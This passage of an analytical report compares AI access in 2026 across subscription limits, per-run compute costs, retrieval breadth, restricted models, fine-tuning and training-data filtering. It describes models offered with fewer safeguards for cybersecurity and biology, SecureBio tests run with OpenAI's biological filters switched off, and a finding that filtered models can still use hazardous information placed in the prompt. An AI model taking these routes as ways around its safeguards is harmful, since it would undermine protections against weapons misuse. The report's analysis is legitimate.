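After subscribers objected, OpenAI cancelled the cut on 29 October and announced that it was doubling limits on all the Pro plans, according to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500, but on the $200 plan, Pro 200, it doubled only the reduced allowance that some subscribers already had. Pro 200 subscribers with the old allowance kept what they had, and Plus didn't change.

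OpenAI doesn't publish the size of these allowances. It used to advertise the $100 plan as five times the usage of Plus and the $200 plan as twenty times. If those multiples still held in October, Pro 100 now has ten times the usage of Plus and Pro 200 still has twenty, so the $200 plan now offers twice the usage of the $100 plan, down from four times.

Subscribers can also lose usage without any change to their plan. In late November, OpenAI said it had corrected a metering mistake made at the launch of GPT-6.2, and that paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster as a result (Barlow, 2026, *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*). At worst, the same allowance then covered about 70% as much work as the week before. A Plus user in TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* would have run out in less than half an hour at that pace, although one user's complaint shows little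 about typical use. OpenAI has also begun testing a single allowance for Chat and Work with some Pro subscribers, and more plans are expected to get it in December, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*. A long agent run would then use up allowance that a subscriber now keeps for ordinary questions.

### Why computing is short

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, read the September changes as a sign that OpenAI was short of compute. The company had just launched dots, personal agents that run in the background all day, which takes far more inference compute than answering a few typed questions.

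The history of the five-hour limit supports this reading. OpenAI dropped the limit for Plus on 13 July, when it released the more efficient GPT-5.6 Sol, and brought it back on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) explained the return as a way to manage computing resources while keeping weekly usage generous. A weekly limit caps total use but doesn't stop everybody from working at the same hour. A provider can't save idle capacity from the night for the afternoon, so it has an interest in spreading use across the day.

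Subscribers also compete for chips with customers who pay more per unit of compute. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can use over 40% of its inference compute. The remaining 60% of the compute would then bring in 90% of the revenue, or about six times as much per unit. When chips are scarce, those serving subscribers could bring in much more revenue if they served other customers.

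OpenAI doubled two Pro allowances within a month of announcing a cut, so it must have had some spare capacity despite the shortage. Competition also discourages cuts. Megalaa and colleagues partly credit OpenAI's free resets of usage limits for a surge in the use of Codex, and say the goodwill from those resets forced Anthropic to abandon several planned cuts.

### Anthropic's plans

Anthropic divides its subscriptions in much the same way. Claude subscribers see meters that show usage from 0 to 100%, one over five hours, another over seven days, and sometimes a third for a particular model such as Fable. The more expensive plans, Max 5x and Max 20x, are named as multiples of the Pro plan, which costs about $20, so buyers can compare the plans but can't tell how many tokens each one includes.

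Anthropic has moved further away from flat fees for businesses. Until May 2026 it charged $40 a month for a standard seat and $200 for a premium one, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*. It now charges for the seat and bills tokens separately. Forrester says Anthropic made the change because the old fees worked only while most people used a small part of what they had paid for, and automated agents can use far more than a person can.

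### How much usage a flat fee buys

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis bought every paid OpenAI and Anthropic plan and ran long coding tasks on each until it reached its weekly limit. It then calculated what the same tokens would have cost at per-token prices, as Tom's Guide describes in *'The math doesn't work'*. TechSpot reported that the tokens from a fully used $200 ChatGPT plan would have cost as much as $14,000 a month, and those from a $200 Claude plan about $8,000. SemiAnalysis said people had widely believed the figure was about $2,000.

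These figures use list prices, so the developers' losses are smaller than they suggest. SemiAnalysis also estimated that a developer loses money once the average subscriber uses more than 11.4% of the allowance on ChatGPT's $20 and $100 plans, or about 20% on Claude's equivalents. If the $100 ChatGPT plan had a quarter of the $200 plan's allowance, full use was worth $3,500 at list prices, and 11.4% of that is $400. For Claude's $100 plan, 20% of $2,000 is also $400. In both cases $100 covers the cost of serving $400 worth of tokens, so SemiAnalysis must have assumed that serving a token costs about a quarter of its list price. On that assumption, a subscriber who used a $200 plan to the limit cost OpenAI about $3,500 a month and Anthropic about $2,000.

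Few subscribers use all that their plan allows. Someone who asks a few questions a week may well cost the provider less than the fee, and such customers help pay for those who run agents all day. The subsidy therefore goes mostly to people who have long tasks and the skill to set up agents for them.

SemiAnalysis measured the plans again with a finer method for its 5 October article. Its researchers sent repeated requests that consisted almost entirely of one type of token, such as new input or output, and recorded how far the provider's usage meter moved. This gave a separate rate for each plan, model and type of token. The rates don't follow list prices closely, so the same $200 Claude plan can be worth very different amounts depending on the model and the task.

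In June, OpenAI's $200 plan had bought 1.75 times as much as Anthropic's, but in October Megalaa and colleagues found that Anthropic's subscriptions offered at least five times as much value as OpenAI's. If the two comparisons cover similar plans, the ratio shifted almost ninefold in four months. The halving of OpenAI's $200 plan would account for a factor of two, and the rest could come from new models, unannounced changes to the limits or the new method. OpenAI has since raised its Pro allowances and corrected its meter, so the October comparison is probably out of date too.

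The newest models may not stay in flat-fee plans. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* suggests that developers could sell the most expensive ones only by the token. Subscribers with heavy workloads would then lose the subsidy on the models where it is worth most.

### What a 100-million-token run costs

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At their developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 at about half the cost, but DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier.

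The $85 works out to 85 cents per million tokens, although Opus 4.6 output costs $25 per million. The average is lower because most of an agent's tokens go to rereading, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached.

Pricing every token as output can greatly overstate the cost of a run. One widely repeated estimate put a 100-million-token run on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* points out that this figure prices every token as output, at $125 per million. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* reports that Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so a Mythos run with the same mix of tokens would cost about $425.

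The same approach gives an estimate for OpenAI's current models. Suppose that 96 million of the tokens are cached input, 3 million are new input and 1 million are output. At Opus 4.6 prices, with cached input at a tenth of the regular input price, this mix costs $88, close to what AISI paid. The table applies the same mix to OpenAI's late-November prices for Work and Codex.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | Total |
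|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $38.40 | $24.00 | $40.00 | $102.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $96.00 | $30.00 | $50.00 | $176.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $9.60 | $6.00 | $10.00 | $25.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.96 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $1.76 |

Without caching, the GPT-6.2 Astra run would cost $832, so a badly designed agent can cost eight times as much as a good one for the same work. Real runs often end early. In AISI's earlier cyber tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10, and none reached $60.

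### One run compared with a month's subscription

The next table compares the $102 Astra run with each personal plan. The third column shows how many runs the monthly fee would buy at per-token prices. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many runs the plan's allowance would have covered, based on SemiAnalysis's June figures and the multiples the plans advertised at that time.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Runs at per-token prices | Runs within the June allowance |
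|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | $0 and $8 | Less than 0.1 | None, as the plans don't include Astra |
| Plus | $20 | 0.2 | About 7 |
| Pro 100 | $100 | 1 | About 34 |
| Pro 200 | $200 | 2 | About 137 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | 5 | Plan did not yet exist |

The June estimates could now be off several-fold, because OpenAI has since changed the models, the allowances and how it measures usage. Even so, a Plus subscriber can probably fit at least one such run into a month. According to Bowley, AISI's best Opus 4.6 run took around ten hours, so a Plus subscriber would probably hit the five-hour limit during the run and have to wait.

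A Plus or Pro subscriber who runs out can buy credits, and the Astra run would take about 2,560 of them. According to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* and its other help pages, credits pay for more usage but don't unlock models, so a free user has to upgrade first. The chemist on the free plan could therefore run Astra on the battery question overnight for about $120, including a month of Plus. That is a lot of money in much of the world, but many individuals could afford it. It is also within the $100 to $200 a month that OpenAI says companies spend on Codex per developer, on average.

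### Many runs

Making a hundred overnight attempts at the battery question, as the company can, would cost the chemist about $10,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra or $2,600 on GPT-6.2 Sol. The chemist could afford a hundred attempts on GPT-6 Luna, which would cost $176, but Luna is a much weaker model.

An agent that did ten-hour runs back to back would complete 72 in a month, for about $7,400 at Astra's per-token prices. By the June estimate, a $200 subscription would have covered that and nearly a second agent. An individual can therefore keep one strong agent busy all month only while the developer is willing to lose money on the plan. A hundred such agents would cost about $740,000 a month, which no personal plan would cover.

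Some companies also find such bills hard to manage. Uber used up its annual budget for coding agents in four months and then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month, with exceptions on request, according to SemiAnalysis. That limit would pay for about 15 of the Astra runs per employee each month. SecurityWeek reports that an unnamed company ran up a $500 million Claude bill in one month because it had not limited employees' use.

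SecurityWeek also reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks spent more than $1 million on tokens to have Claude Mythos examine the company's source code, and that the model found more than two dozen critical vulnerabilities. That is about $40,000 per vulnerability, which a large security company may consider good value. At the estimated $425 per run of 100 million tokens, $1 million would pay for about 2,350 runs, while the volunteers who maintain a free software library could pay for one or two.

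## What each tier can search and read

More inference compute lets a model do more with the material it has, while retrieval breadth determines what material it can search and read. Retrieval breadth is separate from what the model memorised in training and how long it may think. GPT-6 Astra has probably memorised the standard explanations of why batteries lose capacity, and at a higher thinking level it could compare them at length. But it can't work out what happened in a company's own battery tests without reading the records.

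### How a system looks things up

The model writes a query, and a search engine ranks the documents in a collection against it. Keyword search looks for the query's words and gives rare words more weight, usually with the standard formula, BM25. Dense retrieval converts the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for the closest matches. A typical system, like the one in *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025), cuts the top documents into chunks, ranks the chunks and passes only the best few to the model.

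The chunks go into the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. Google equates a window of 1 million tokens with about 1,500 pages. The window also has to hold the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, the model's reasoning and the answer, so the retrieved text gets only part of it.

A research agent searches and reads many times, using what it has read to write each new query. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the company's research tool proposes a plan that the user can edit, searches the sources the user allows, and produces a report with citations.

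Errors can build up over a long search. *FineVerify* (2026) split each question in BrowseComp-Plus, a test for research agents, into about 13 sub-questions. An agent with an independent 95% chance of answering each sub-question correctly would get all 13 right about half the time.

### The open web, licensed sources and private files

Almost everyone can search the open web, since OpenAI and Anthropic both include web search in their free plans. The free user and the $500 subscriber can find the same open-access battery papers, but the subscriber's agent can read more of them.

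Licensed material includes paywalled journals, market data and legal databases. OpenAI lets deep research use what it calls "authenticated industry data services", depending on the plan and region. A ChatGPT subscription doesn't replace a subscription to the service, because OpenAI doesn't let a connected app override the provider's permissions. Since August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers can also sign in to some websites through the browser in ChatGPT Work. A chemist with a university library login might therefore get the agent to read a paywalled paper, if the publisher permits it, while one without a login would have to buy the paper or rely on the abstract.

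OpenAI restricts some search tools by profession. Eligible clinicians in the United States can use a plugin with nine apps for searching medical research, clinical trials and other healthcare sources. These sources are public, so the plugin makes searching more convenient but doesn't give clinicians access to closed material.

Private collections include email, company files and case records. A connector links the AI system to the account that holds them, such as a Google Drive or SharePoint account. The system can read only what that account can open, so one employee may be able to search a much wider range of material than another with an identical ChatGPT seat. For example, a partner in a law firm may be able to search files that a trainee can't.

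### What the plans include

The table compares context windows and research tools. The ChatGPT windows come from *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan* (AI Toolbox, 2026), where a software vendor reproduces OpenAI's September figures. OpenAI's *Pricing* describes the deep research allowances only in words. The Claude rows come from Anthropic's plan table, and the Gemini rows show Google's limits from spring 2026.

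| Plan | Context window (tokens) | Research tool |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | 27,000 | "Limited" |
| ChatGPT Plus | 54,000 for quick answers, 256,000 for reasoning | "Expanded" |
| ChatGPT Pro | 128,000 for quick answers, 400,000 for reasoning | "Maximum" |
| Claude Free | Up to 1 million, depending on the model | Not included |
| Claude paid plans | Up to 1 million, depending on the model | Included |
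| Gemini without a plan | 32,000 | 5 reports a month |
| Google AI Plus | 128,000 | 12 reports a day |
| Google AI Pro | 1 million | 20 reports a day |
| Google AI Ultra | 1 million | 120 reports a day |

The tiers on ChatGPT differ more in usable space than in the window sizes in the table. OpenAI estimates that a free user can put in about 12 pages of text, and a Pro subscriber using a reasoning model about 680. That is enough for one battery paper on the free tier and several dozen on Pro. The Pro window is 15 times as large but holds 57 times as many pages, probably because the system's instructions and the space reserved for the answer fill most of a small window.

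Through the API, where companies pay per token, GPT-6 Astra accepts 1.05 million tokens, about four times the Plus reasoning window. AI Toolbox notes that OpenAI charges double for input above 272,000 tokens.

Anthropic offers its longest context windows to free as well as paying Claude users. Free users would have trouble making full use of them, though, because their allowance is small and large files use it up faster.

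Google's old quotas gave an Ultra subscriber up to 3,600 research reports in a 30-day month, 720 times as many as a free user. On 20 May 2026, Google replaced them with a single computing allowance, which Deep Research uses up faster than ordinary chat. 9to5Google (2026) reported that AI Pro had four times the free allowance and the $200 Ultra plan had 20 times the Pro allowance. The $200 plan therefore had 80 times the free allowance, a much smaller ratio than the old 720 for anyone who used Gemini only for research.

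OpenAI used to publish its quotas too, but now shows subscribers their remaining tasks in the product. In April 2025 it allowed 5 deep research tasks a month on the free plan, 25 on Plus and 250 on Pro, according to The Decoder. Free users got only a lightweight version, which scored 45.6% on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The standard version scored 51.5%, a small difference compared with the number of tasks, which was fifty times higher on Pro than on the free plan.

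Free users have gained some connectors. In October 2026 OpenAI made iCloud email and calendars available on every ChatGPT plan, and let free users in the United States connect their financial accounts. The limits on free users mostly affect work material. In June, ChatGPT's free plan had no apps for internal company tools and no "company knowledge", OpenAI's feature for searching an organisation's connected sources. Anthropic includes connectors on every plan but offers enterprise search only on Team and Enterprise.

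### More searches with the same model

Research agents usually do better when they can search more. *DeepDive* (2025) raised the limit on tool calls, such as searching or opening a page, for a model with 32 billion parameters, and the model's BrowseComp score rose steadily. *BrowseMaster* (2025) also found that accuracy on BrowseComp rose with the number of searches, and fewer than ten were often too few for hard questions. The BrowseMaster agent writes small programs that run many searches at once. It averaged 12 tool calls each time, compared with one for a rival agent.

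A long search, like heavy token use, can also be a sign that the agent is stuck. *DeepDive* ran its model several times on each of 266 BrowseComp questions. Majority voting raised accuracy from 12.0% to 18.8%, and choosing the answer that took the fewest tool calls raised it even more.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because each extra search also gives the model more text to process and another round of reasoning. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) uses the number of tool calls as its measure of inference compute. Extra computing would probably have produced some of the improvement without any new material. In *FineVerify*, GPT-5-mini answered 53.3% of 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with one attempt, and 64.0% with four attempts and a method for checking the answers piece by piece. It could search the same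 collection in both cases.

### When more documents don't help

A fixed collection allows a cleaner test because researchers can change the documents or the search method and keep everything else the same. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, including human-checked evidence for each question (*Self-Evolving Search Index*, 2026).

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested retrieval on a collection made about ten times larger by adding ordinary web pages, and found that BM25 retrieved the evidence more reliably while dense retrieval became less reliable. BM25 may have improved because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare. The decline in dense retrieval may be overstated, because the paper counted every added page as irrelevant and some may have contained useful evidence. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025)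 also found that dense retrieval got worse as collections grew, and that it lost more accuracy than a method in which a model generates the identifier of the document to retrieve.

The best search method can depend on the size of the collection. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared several methods on collections ranging from 1,144 to 511,959 documents, using the same questions and evidence throughout. The leading method changed as the collection grew, and BM25 performed best at large sizes. A company that tests search methods on a few thousand files could choose one that works poorly on its full archive.

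*From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) tested agents on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, keeping the questions and their evidence fixed while increasing the collection from about 100,000 documents to 800,000. The researchers' own agent, which gets references and statistics from an index before it opens any text, stayed between 70% and 74% accuracy at almost constant cost. Another agent, which searches the raw files with terminal commands, became less accurate and more expensive. The researchers suggest that its searches scanned more text and that matches and error messages accumulated in its context window.

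In the experiments that keep the evidence fixed, the added documents are mostly distractions, so the results show the harm of a larger collection without the usual benefit. A company that connects ten more years of battery records adds distractions too, but it may also add the one test that answers the question. With a good index, the distractions seem to do little harm.

### What searching costs

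Retrieval uses inference compute because the model has to process whatever it finds. OpenAI says the amount of context, tool use and information retrieval affect how quickly Pro subscribers use up their allowance. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* warns that connectors are "token-intensive". Compacting a long conversation to fit the context window also uses more of a Claude user's allowance.

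Suppose an agent makes 30 searches and each returns 5,000 tokens. It collects 150,000 tokens of results, but if it rereads everything after each search, it processes about 2.3 million. At the November price of GPT-6.2 Astra, with cached text at the lower rate, this would cost about $2.07 before the model generated any output. Ten searches would cost about 49 cents, so tripling the number of searches would more than quadruple the cost. *CORE* (2026) notes that the full cost depends on the length of the run, this repeated processing and any calls to other models, as well as the size of the search results.

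Differences in retrieval and inference compute therefore compound. Five of those results would nearly fill the free ChatGPT window, so the system would have to summarise or drop some before reading much. A Pro subscriber's agent could hold all 30 in context and keep searching.

Stronger models also seem to make better use of extra searching. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a test that combines web browsing with images, found that more rounds of interaction helped a 235-billion-parameter model more than an 8-billion-parameter version. Top-plan subscribers therefore get both more searches and a model that makes better use of them.

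### A weaker model with a law firm's archive

A law firm that can't send client files to an outside provider might run an open-weight model on its own computers. That model can search the files for what the firm's clients have accepted to settle a certain kind of dispute, while an outsider with GPT-6 Pro and the open web can only estimate this from published cases. But the outsider will probably get a better answer about how a new statute applies to an unusual contract, because the statute is public and the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

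For a mixture of questions, a rough estimate is

share answered correctly = share whose evidence the system can reach × share of those it answers correctly.

Suppose GPT-6 Pro can reach the evidence for 30% of the questions and answers 90% of those correctly, for a total of 27%. If the firm's model can reach the evidence for 80% and answers half of those correctly, its total is 40%. The weaker model wins when its advantage in reach is proportionally larger than its disadvantage in skill. (The estimate leaves out questions that a model can answer from memory.)

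The firm's model still has to be good enough to use the archive. In *CAFE* (2026), a small open model with 7 billion parameters could search the BrowseComp-Plus collection but matched the reference answer on only 4.4% of the questions. Further training raised this to 7.7%. GPT-5-mini scored 53.3%, but on a subset of the questions and with a different scoring method. The small model did little better on a measure that gives partial credit, so strict scoring probably explains little of the difference. At a 7.7% success rate, the firm's model would correctly answer only about 6% of the questions in the example, far fewer than GPT-6 Pro.

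*Less LLM, More Documents* presents a larger document collection as a possible substitute for a larger model. The researchers split a collection into equal parts, give models of different sizes access to more and more of them, and look for the point at which a small model with more documents matches a large one with fewer. A law firm could run the same test on its own archive before paying for better hardware.

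If the firm decides it can share its files with OpenAI, it can search its archive with a strong model. OpenAI requires at least two seats for a Business workspace, and two Standard seats cost $50 a month with monthly billing. These seats include connected apps, company knowledge, deep research and some use of GPT-6 Pro. An outsider who pays ten times as much for the top personal plan still has no access to the archive.

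## What the model was trained on, and who can add to it

When a law firm connects its archive to a model, the model can read the documents, but its parameters don't change. Training the model on the archive would change the parameters and widen the scope of its training data. What the model learned could then affect every later answer, whether or not it searches the archive.

Unlike trained knowledge, retrieved text takes up space in the context window. But a model can't reliably cite the document it learned something from, and what it learned goes out of date. It also can't apply the firm's file permissions to that knowledge, so a trainee might get an answer based on files that only partners may open.

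Most users can't alter the model. ChatGPT's saved memories and custom instructions are text that the system puts in the context window. OpenAI may train later models on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but users can't decide what a model learns from those chats.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for research in biology and drug discovery, and offers it only to organisations it has approved. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the June version is GPT-5.5, the flagship model at the time, with further training on life-science data. OpenAI also trained it not to refuse advanced biology questions, although it should still refuse requests that would help someone make a biological weapon.

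Anyone can use the tools, not only approved customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a free plugin that connects models, including ordinary ones in Codex, to more than 50 public databases and biology tools. In Buntz's interview *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI's Joy Jiao said the plugin's workflows run well with GPT-5.5, and that Rosalind brings deeper knowledge of biochemistry to interpreting the results.

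The table shows how much the June model improved on GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Turning molecules into drugs | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic data | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% |
| LabWorkBench | How changes to a lab protocol affect the result | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% |

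These are modest gains on OpenAI's own tests. Jiao said that outside experts wrote the scoring rubrics but GPT-5.5 did the grading. The LabWorkBench result is probably the most convincing, because its data are unpublished and neither model could have memorised the answers.

The extra training helped less in areas it didn't cover. OpenAI did not specifically train the June model on virology, and it scored below GPT-5.5 on one virology test. GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model using about ten times the inference compute, beat Rosalind on the virology and biological-threat tests. A general model with more compute can therefore outperform a specialised model on questions outside its speciality.

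The April model also did well on unpublished RNA sequences from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. OpenAI compared the model's best submission out of ten with 57 earlier scores from human experts. It ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what sequences do and around the 84th at generating new ones. A laboratory that couldn't tell which of the ten was best would get less from the model than these figures suggest.

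OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers for approved customers. Discovery, for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, uses Rosalind 5.5 with stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology, and some of its customers can also use the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Businesses worldwide can apply. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic labs in October, but only labs at US universities can apply. When OpenAI launched Rosalind, Digital Rights Foundation had already asked in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) how researchers outside Western institutions would get fair access.

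OpenAI charges $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Rosalind Research, 50% more than for GPT-6 Astra. If the new model saves tokens at the rates in the table, a job would cost 4% to 42% more than on Astra.

### Knowing more and refusing less

An approved customer may get a model that was trained on a wider range of data than the public one, refuses fewer requests, or both, as with the June Rosalind. Developers market all of these as restricted versions, including models that refuse fewer requests but weren't trained on a wider range of data.

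OpenAI's Daybreak programme mostly gives cybersecurity customers models that refuse less. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write a working demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and OpenAI said at the model's launch that it would offer less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak. One Daybreak option runs on GPT-5.6 Sol at Sol's normal price. Anthropic's restricted Mythos model may be similar, since OpenAI describes it as Fable, Anthropic's public model, "with fewer safeguards".

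Filters and refusals can keep much of a model's knowledge from its users. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks than any model the group had tested before. In other SecureBio tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two benchmarks, but did better than most models on the questions they answered.

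A specialised model can look more knowledgeable than it is if the general model it's compared with refuses some questions, because a refused question normally scores zero. Suppose GPT-5.5 could answer 63.2% of the LabWorkBench questions correctly, the same as Rosalind, but refused 12% of them at random. Its score would fall to about 55.6%, almost exactly what OpenAI reported. However, refusals are short, so a model that refused often should use fewer tokens, and GPT-5.5 used more than Rosalind. This suggests that refusals don't explain the whole gap.

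A developer can loosen a public model's safeguards for an approved user without training a new model. But if the model never learned the material, the user needs another model or a way to supply the missing information.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 on "diverse datasets", including information publicly available on the internet. It describes Rosalind's additional material just as generally, as "training data related to beneficial life sciences capability". Outsiders therefore know that Rosalind's training data is broader than GPT-5.5's, but not whether the extra material consists of journal articles, purchased laboratory records or practice problems.

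For some restricted models, we can only guess whether the training differs from that of the general model. GPT-6 Astra Law requires approval and costs the same as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI calls it a "model configuration", which could mean that it was trained further on legal material or that it is the same model with different instructions and tools.

Developers can disclose more than this. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) published a summary of the training data for its open-weight model Apertus 1.5, following a format set under the EU's AI Act. The format covers the data's overall size and general characteristics. Such a summary can show that a model learned from a certain kind of source, but usually not whether it learned from a particular document.

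### Training a model on a customer's own data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In the simplest version, the customer supplies sample requests with good answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a way of grading the answers. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

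Changing every parameter of a large model is expensive, so many customers train a small addition instead. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers called matrices. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + B × A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many, and the customer trains only those.

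The training itself can be cheap. In August 2024, OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens to fine-tune GPT-4o, its main model at the time. Training three times on 10 million tokens of battery records would have cost $750. The customer then paid 50% more per token to use the fine-tuned model than the ordinary one. Preparing the data and testing the result could easily cost more than the training.

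Fine-tuning can substantially improve a model's performance on a narrow task. In a December 2024 demonstration, OpenAI and a scientist from Berkeley Lab used about 1,100 examples to fine-tune the small model o1-mini to identify the gene behind a rare disease from a patient's symptoms. Its first guess was correct in about 31% of cases, up from 17% before fine-tuning. The larger o1, without fine-tuning, was correct in 25%. This was a developer's demonstration on a task that suited the method, so it doesn't show how much a typical customer would gain.

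Fine-tuning is a less reliable way to teach a model facts than letting it look them up. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2023) found that retrieval consistently worked better than training on the same text. The battery company would probably do best to keep its test records searchable and use fine-tuning for a skill, such as predicting a battery's lifetime from its first hundred charges.

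Some partners get more than a standard fine-tuning service. OpenAI worked with Retro Biosciences, whose scientists used a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, to redesign proteins that help turn adult cells into stem cells. Even for customers approved to use Rosalind, OpenAI says that using internal data is "not fully available out of the box" and may require custom work.

Anyone with the hardware and skill can fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the result. The developer of a closed model decides whether customers can fine-tune it, and normally keeps the resulting parameters. If the developer retires the model, customers have to repeat the fine-tuning on a newer one.

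### Models for governments

Governments often get the same models as businesses, but in a more secure setting. OpenAI's enterprise price list adds 10% for using its models in an environment that meets FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, but this surcharge doesn't pay for any additional training.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended GPT-Rosalind access to US government partners and vetted developers working on biodefence. This gives officials a specialised model, but drug companies can apply for it too. OpenAI is also exploring protein and catalyst design with Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it hasn't said that any model was trained on the laboratory's restricted data.

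Some models are built specifically for governments. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov for US national security agencies. It said the models refused less when given classified information, understood intelligence and defence documents better, and were better at languages important to national security. The last two differences suggest additional training. In November 2024, the data company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned on material including military doctrine and international humanitarian law.

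Neither announcement said that the company had trained a model on classified records. That is only weak evidence that nobody has, because a government that commissioned such training would have good reason to keep it secret. The official statements do establish that some models are reserved for governments and that at least one had extra training on military material.

### Removing hazardous material from training data

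Developers can also narrow a public model's training data. They run a classifier over the training text and remove documents that might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, using filters it had developed for GPT-4o.

In Anthropic's published experiment from the same month, filtering reduced a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have given 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Anthropic found no significant loss in general abilities such as mathematics and coding.

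In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material about biological threats. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute and had no observed effect on unrelated abilities. The models still largely lacked knowledge of the subject after further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about it. But they could use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, so a user with the right documents could get around some of the filtering.

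In both experiments, filtering reduced general ability only slightly. But general ability is a poor measure of the effect on a vaccine researcher, who may need some of the same virology that a filter removes. Both experiments also used models far smaller than today's flagships. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in SecureBio's tests suggest that it learned a lot of sensitive biology, whatever OpenAI removed from its training data. For now, the difference between what public and approved users can get from the model probably comes more from safeguards on its answers than from filtering.

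### Whether large customers gain a lasting advantage

The argument that large organisations will gain a lasting advantage from their data depends on four premises:

1. They have useful data that the developers of general models lack.
2. Training on the data helps more than letting an ordinary model search it.
3. The benefit survives the release of better general models.
4. Competitors can't get the same benefit.

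The premise about useful data is the easiest to accept. Drug companies hold unpublished results from failed experiments, and the battery company has years of test records. Some of this material may be too disorganised to train on, but a large company can pay people to clean it up.

The evidence that training works better than retrieval is mixed. In the rare-disease demonstration, training clearly improved a skill that the customer could grade, but retrieval did better on factual knowledge. A company that only needs to find things in its records may gain nothing by training a model on them.

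General models have overtaken specialised ones before. In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on a mixture of general text and 363 billion tokens of financial documents. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al.) found that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on most of the tasks compared. GPT-4 answered about 76% of questions about financial reports correctly, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was better at identifying the names of people and organisations.

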